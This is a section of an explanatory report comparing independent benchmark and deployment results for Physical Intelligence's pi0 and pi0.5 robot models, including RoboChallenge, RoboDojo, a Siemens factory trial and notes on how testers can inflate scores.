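MESA is a newer simulated benchmark designed so that the picture alone doesn't reveal the task. Every scene contains several objects and several places to put them. MESA also records when the robot completes a different task from the one in the instruction. The language-following rate is S / (S + D), where S is the share of trials in which the robot completes the right task and D is the share in which it completes a wrong one.

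Wilcox and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 7,000 simulated single-arm demonstrations before testing it, so their results do not describe the DROID checkpoints as downloaded. π0.5 had the highest average success rate on that arm, at 52.0%, compared with 35.3% for π0-FAST and 31.7% for π0. On the kinds of task it had trained on, π0.5 succeeded in 62.8% of trials and had a language-following rate of 87.6%. With kinds of object missing from the fine-tuning data, these figures fell to 26.4% and 44.1%. Together, the figures imply that the robot completed the wrong task in about a third of trials with the new kinds of object, compared with about 9% on the familiar tasks. In many of the failures, therefore, the robot could carry out the movement but did not pick out the right object or destination.

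The same study measured how much π0's earlier training on robot data helps by comparing it with a model of the same design that started from PaliGemma. On the single arm, π0 averaged 31.7% and the PaliGemma model 22.8%. On a two-armed robot, π0 had no advantage, with 29.6% to the other model's 30.4%, even though π0's training data had included similar two-armed machines.

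## Tests after fine-tuning on other robots and tasks

openpi has ready-made checkpoints for the DROID setup, but most robots differ from it, and on those the released models may not work at all without further training. Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LAP*, a study from Princeton University with one co-author, Allen Z. Ren, at Physical Intelligence. They ran five released models as downloaded: π0.5-DROID, the π0.5 base model and three from other developers (X-VLA, MolmoAct and OpenVLA). They used three unfamiliar robots, with two tasks per robot and 20 trials per task. None of the five models completed a single trial.

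One of the three robots was a Franka arm, the kind that DROID uses, but with a different gripper and wrist camera. π0.5-DROID performed strongly on the standard DROID setup but failed every time on this modified one. According to Zha and colleagues, the models had become tied to the control conventions of particular robots. The basic design of π0 and π0.5 does not seem to be the obstacle. The team trained its own models of both designs on public data, with movements expressed as shifts of the gripper, and its best comparison model succeeded about half as often on the new robots as the team's own method, LAP-3B, which averaged just over 50%.

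None of this contradicts Physical Intelligence's claims, but it means the fine-tuning claim matters more to most robot owners than the out-of-the-box claim.

### Table30: thirty tasks on four types of robot

The Chinese robotics company Dexmal runs RoboChallenge, an online service for testing robot models on real machines. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025), from Dexmal and the AI platform Hugging Face, describe it in *RoboChallenge*. Its first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tabletop tasks on four types of robot: a UR5 arm, a Franka arm, a small ARX-5 arm and a two-armed machine modelled on ALOHA. Entrants download up to 1,000 demonstrations per task, fine-tune their models on them and control the robots over the internet. RoboChallenge's staff set out the objects and score ten trials of each task.

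The organisers fine-tuned π0.5 and π0 separately for each task, which took about a day per task on a machine with eight graphics cards. π0.5 succeeded in about 43% of its 300 trials and π0 in 28%. College volunteers tried a less demanding approach, combining about 50 demonstrations from each task and training one model for each type of robot. Success fell to 17.7% for π0.5 and 9% for π0. Using less data, mixing tasks and having different people train the models could each have contributed to the drop.

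The averages hide very large differences between tasks. These are some of the results for the models trained on one task at a time, with the progress score in brackets:

| Task | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack three bowls | 100% (99.5) | 100% (98.5) |
| Turn on a tap | 100% (99) | 20% (23) |
| Put a pair of shoes on a rack | 90% (90.5) | 80% (77) |
| Plug in a network cable | 20% (65) | 20% (45) |
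| Fold a dishcloth | 20% (24) | 0% (32) |
| Put three books in their places on a shelf | 0% (60) | 0% (24.5) |
| Press three coloured buttons in order | 0% (0) | 0% (39) |

A robot stacking bowls can see what to do next, because any bowl not yet stacked is still in view on the table. But in the button task, the scene can look the same before and after the arm presses the pink button. Like the checkpoint tested at Penn, every model in the first round of tests had no memory of earlier images, so it could not tell whether to press pink again or move on to blue. The models averaged 5% success on the three tasks of this kind, compared with 22% on all tasks. Lack of memory does not fully explain π0.5's progress score of zero on the button task, however, because pressing the first button requires no memory.

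Each task had only ten trials, so even a perfect score is consistent with a true success rate of about 70%. Yakefu and colleagues were impressed that the mixed π0.5 beat the separately trained version on some tasks, but its lead in opening a drawer was five successes to four. The overall lead of π0.5 over π0 is much better supported, because each model had 300 trials.

### How a tester can raise the score

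The RoboChallenge team had seen the measured success rate for the same model, task and objects vary from 0% to 100% between test sessions. To find out how much the tester matters, it had three groups of people set out the objects for two tasks. The first group had recorded the training demonstrations and tried to imitate them, the second had only just read the instructions, and the third were the models' developers, who wanted a good result.

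The developers got the best scores. They watched where the robot succeeded and placed the objects there in later trials, though the placements looked random. When the team plotted the positions of a box, it found a "sweet spot" where the robot was more likely to succeed. The newcomers' results were unstable because the newcomers sometimes placed objects in good or bad spots by accident.

A developer can therefore report every trial honestly and still publish a success rate that other users will not reach. This is a reason to be cautious about any company's tests of its own model, including those by Physical Intelligence and Dexmal. The experiment provides no evidence that Physical Intelligence's testers placed objects this way.

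RoboChallenge addresses this by showing the tester a faint image of a past starting scene on top of the live camera picture. The tester moves the objects until the two match, so every model faces the same placements. The reference scenes come from demonstrations that the organisers hold back from training, but these were recorded in the same sessions as the training data. Table30 scores therefore measure how well a fine-tuned model works in familiar arrangements, and success in a rearranged workspace could be lower.

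### The organiser's own models at the top

π0.5 led the first Table30 ranking in 2025, but newer models have passed it. Dexmal enters its own. *DM0* (2026), the company's paper on its model of that name, reports 62% for versions trained on one task at a time and 37.3% for versions trained on several. In the multi-task category, *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) then reported 45% for a model from Alibaba's Qwen group. These newer multi-task models may have trained on more than the volunteers' 50 demonstrations per task, so their lead over π0.5 need not come entirely from better design.

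RoboChallenge has since added a new set of tasks, Table30 v2. Dexmal's DM0.5 ranked first on it at the end of August 2026, with a success rate of 43.0%, according to the Chinese trade-press article *没有全科优秀，具身模型别想进入百万小时* (齐, 2026). That figure is not comparable with π0.5's 43% on the original Table30 because the tasks have changed. Dexmal has published a version of DM0.5 built for the new benchmark, *DM05-Table30v2-W1*.

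RoboChallenge has a clear conflict of interest, because the presenter of *RoboChallenge Annual Report* (Chen, 2026) is both Dexmal's general manager and a member of the RoboChallenge committee. The standard procedure also does not hide the model's identity from the tester, although Yakefu and colleagues describe a blind version for future competitions. Because entrants run the models on their own computers, the organisers cannot check which model is controlling the robot. However, RoboChallenge publishes videos of the trials, and Qwen beat the host's model, DM0, which shows that outsiders can win.

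### RoboDojo: the same model names, much lower scores

RoboDojo is a benchmark from a group of universities led by the University of Hong Kong, and no company was involved in the official evaluation. It has 18 real-robot tasks, six for each of three types of two-armed robot. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each model 100 demonstrations and ten trials per task. The team restored the starting scene from a reference image before every trial, and three people scored the recordings without knowing which model they were watching.

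π0.5 came first of ten models with a success rate of 12.8%, or 23 of its 180 trials. π0 managed 1.7%, or three trials, all of them stacking bowls. People steering the same robots by remote control succeeded every time, so the hardware was capable of the tasks.

π0.5's success rate varied widely between robots, though each robot had its own tasks. It succeeded in 21.7% of trials on the Piper, 13.3% on the ARX X5 and 3.3% on the Piper X. Its highest success rates on individual tasks were 60% for stacking bowls and 50% for standing bottles upright. It never succeeded at hanging mugs, inserting a charger or putting the cap on a pen.

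RoboDojo's tasks are harder than many in Table30, and each model had fewer demonstrations per task than the specialised Table30 models. RoboDojo's team also did one training run per type of robot, whereas the Table30 organisers trained a separate model for each task. These differences could explain much of the gap between 12.8% and 43%.

They do not easily explain DM0's results. It beat π0.5 by 62% to 43% on Dexmal's benchmark but failed all 180 trials on RoboDojo's robots. Perhaps Dexmal knows how to fine-tune its own model and the RoboDojo team did not find the right settings, or perhaps the model suits Table30 unusually well. In either case, a fine-tuned score depends on who did the training as well as on the original model.

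### A packing job in a Siemens factory

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Siemens tried π0.5 on a real production task at its factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot had to take a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile of similar bags and tuck it into a cardboard box beside the main product. Nothing could stick up above the product, because the box had to close flat.

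The engineers began in a laboratory, where they recorded about 900 practice demonstrations and worked out a method that the robot could follow. A person would normally shake the bag to settle its contents. The team dropped this step because it was hard to demonstrate consistently and because π0.5, which has no memory, struggles with repeated movements. Instead, one arm lifted the bag so that gravity settled the contents, and the other arm pressed it into place.

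The team then had about two weeks in the factory. They recorded 693 demonstrations with few bags, settled contents and easy starting positions, then 199 in which the robot had to reposition awkward bags, and finally 1,401 with full, jumbled bins. Another 242 showed recovery from mistakes such as a failed grasp. The 2,535 demonstrations totaled about 10 hours. After each round, the team fine-tuned π0.5 through openpi and required at least 70% success before moving on to harder conditions.

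The final success rates "did not meet expectations", and the team gave no figure. In the two final tests without simplifications, the robot faced a bin of 30 bags, with one minute for each. The percentages in the team's breakdown of errors would fit 13 failures per bin, or a success rate of about 57%. They would also fit roughly twice as many failures, so the rate could have been below 20%.

In 65% of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. The robot picked up more than one bag in 23%, did not fully insert the bag in 15% and grasped it badly in 15%. Some attempts had several errors. The engineers traced many failures to cameras with a poor view of the bags. More demonstrations from the same cameras might not fix the problem.

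Speed also matters in a factory. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark on a real Franka arm, tested four public models, including one from openpi. The best of the four took about seven times as long per operation as a person steering the same robot. With up to 30 trials per object, the test could not distinguish the openpi model's performance from that of NVIDIA's GR00T.

### A competition win and a two-day bug

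The team NUS-CLEAR also used a fine-tuned π0.5 to win the REAL-I Challenge, a real-robot competition held at a 2026 robotics conference. Teams had to control a two-armed humanoid using only the organisers' data. The tasks were turning over metal parts, handing a bottle from one hand to the other before placing it on a conveyor belt, and scanning parcels. NUS-CLEAR used openpi to fine-tune π0.5 on about 1,000 demonstrations, and then on about 100 more from the site of the final. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How to Better Train VLAs*.

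NUS-CLEAR removed the shortest and longest 5% of the final demonstrations because many of them showed hesitation or incomplete attempts. It used the removed demonstrations to check whether continued training was making the model forget what it had learned earlier. In the final, the team earned 34.3 of 50 points, including partial credit, and the runner-up earned 33.0.

Individual users can run into trouble long before they have results to score. Tonghe Zhang's diary, *A Rough Road Towards Robot Intelligence* (2025), describes an attempt to fine-tune π0.5 to pick up a T-shirt with YAM arms. Its printed date, 22 January 2025, is almost certainly a year too early, because the diary mentions Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, AI models released in November 2025.

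Zhang's training curves looked good, but the robot's first movement took the grippers far out of position. The cause was an error in normalisation, the rescaling of joint positions and commands to a standard range before training. The data had never been properly rescaled, but the software that ran the robot reversed the rescaling anyway. After Zhang removed that step, the robot began to pick up the T-shirt. The diary shows that a failed deployment may have nothing to do with the model. It gives no number of demonstrations or trials, so it provides evidence about the work involved but little about how well the model performs.

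### Are 1 to 20 hours enough?

Physical Intelligence's claim about 1 to 20 hours of data concerned π0, and outside teams usually count demonstrations instead of hours. RoboDojo's real-robot dataset allows a conversion. Its 1,800 demonstrations contain 1,611,841 frames, recorded at 25 per second:

1,611,841 ÷ 25 = 64,474 seconds, or 17.9 hours

64,474 ÷ 1,800 = about 36 seconds per demonstration

The 100 demonstrations for each task therefore total about one hour, and the 600 for each type of robot total about six hours. The Siemens demonstrations were shorter, about 14 seconds each. Yakefu and colleagues do not say how long the Table30 demonstrations were, so the Table30 hours in the table below are an estimate that assumes 14 to 36 seconds per demonstration.

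| Test | Demonstrations | Hours of data | π0.5 success | π0 success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table30, one model per task | Up to 1,000 per task | Up to 4–10 per task (estimate) | 43% | 28% |
| Table30, one model per robot type | About 50 per task | 0.2–0.5 per task (estimate) | 17.7% | 9% |
| RoboDojo | 100 per task | 1 per task, 6 per robot type | 12.8% | 1.7% |
| Siemens | 2,535 for one task | 10 | Below expectations | Not tested |

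If "enough" means that the robot learns to do the task some of the time, the Table30 results broadly support the company's claim. With a separate model for each task, π0 succeeded at least once in 20 of the 30 tasks, and π0.5 in 23. The RoboDojo results are less favourable, especially for π0, which succeeded at least once in only one of 18 tasks, compared with 11 for π0.5.

Reliable performance was much rarer. π0 reached 90% success on one Table30 task and π0.5 on five, while neither exceeded 60% on any RoboDojo task. Siemens had 10 hours of data for a single job, well within Physical Intelligence's range of 1 to 20 hours, and still fell short of what the factory needed. These results show that an outside team cannot assume that data in that range will produce a dependable robot. They do not refute the company's claim, which was about its own experiments, where the staff knew the model well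 and chose the tasks.

It is also unclear how much of the result comes from π0.5's earlier training. *Colosseum V2* (2026) compared it with ACT, a much smaller model. Under unchanged conditions, ACT scored higher on both single-arm tasks (29.2% against 21.2%) and two-armed ones (44.5% against 12.6%). π0.5 handled visual changes better, and *Colosseum V2* suggests that it may have needed more fine-tuning data. In RoboDojo's simulated tasks, π0.5 scored higher, with 6.9% against ACT's 0.3%. A small model may be the better choice for one fixed job in an unchanging workspace, and a team can find out by training both models on the same demonstrations.
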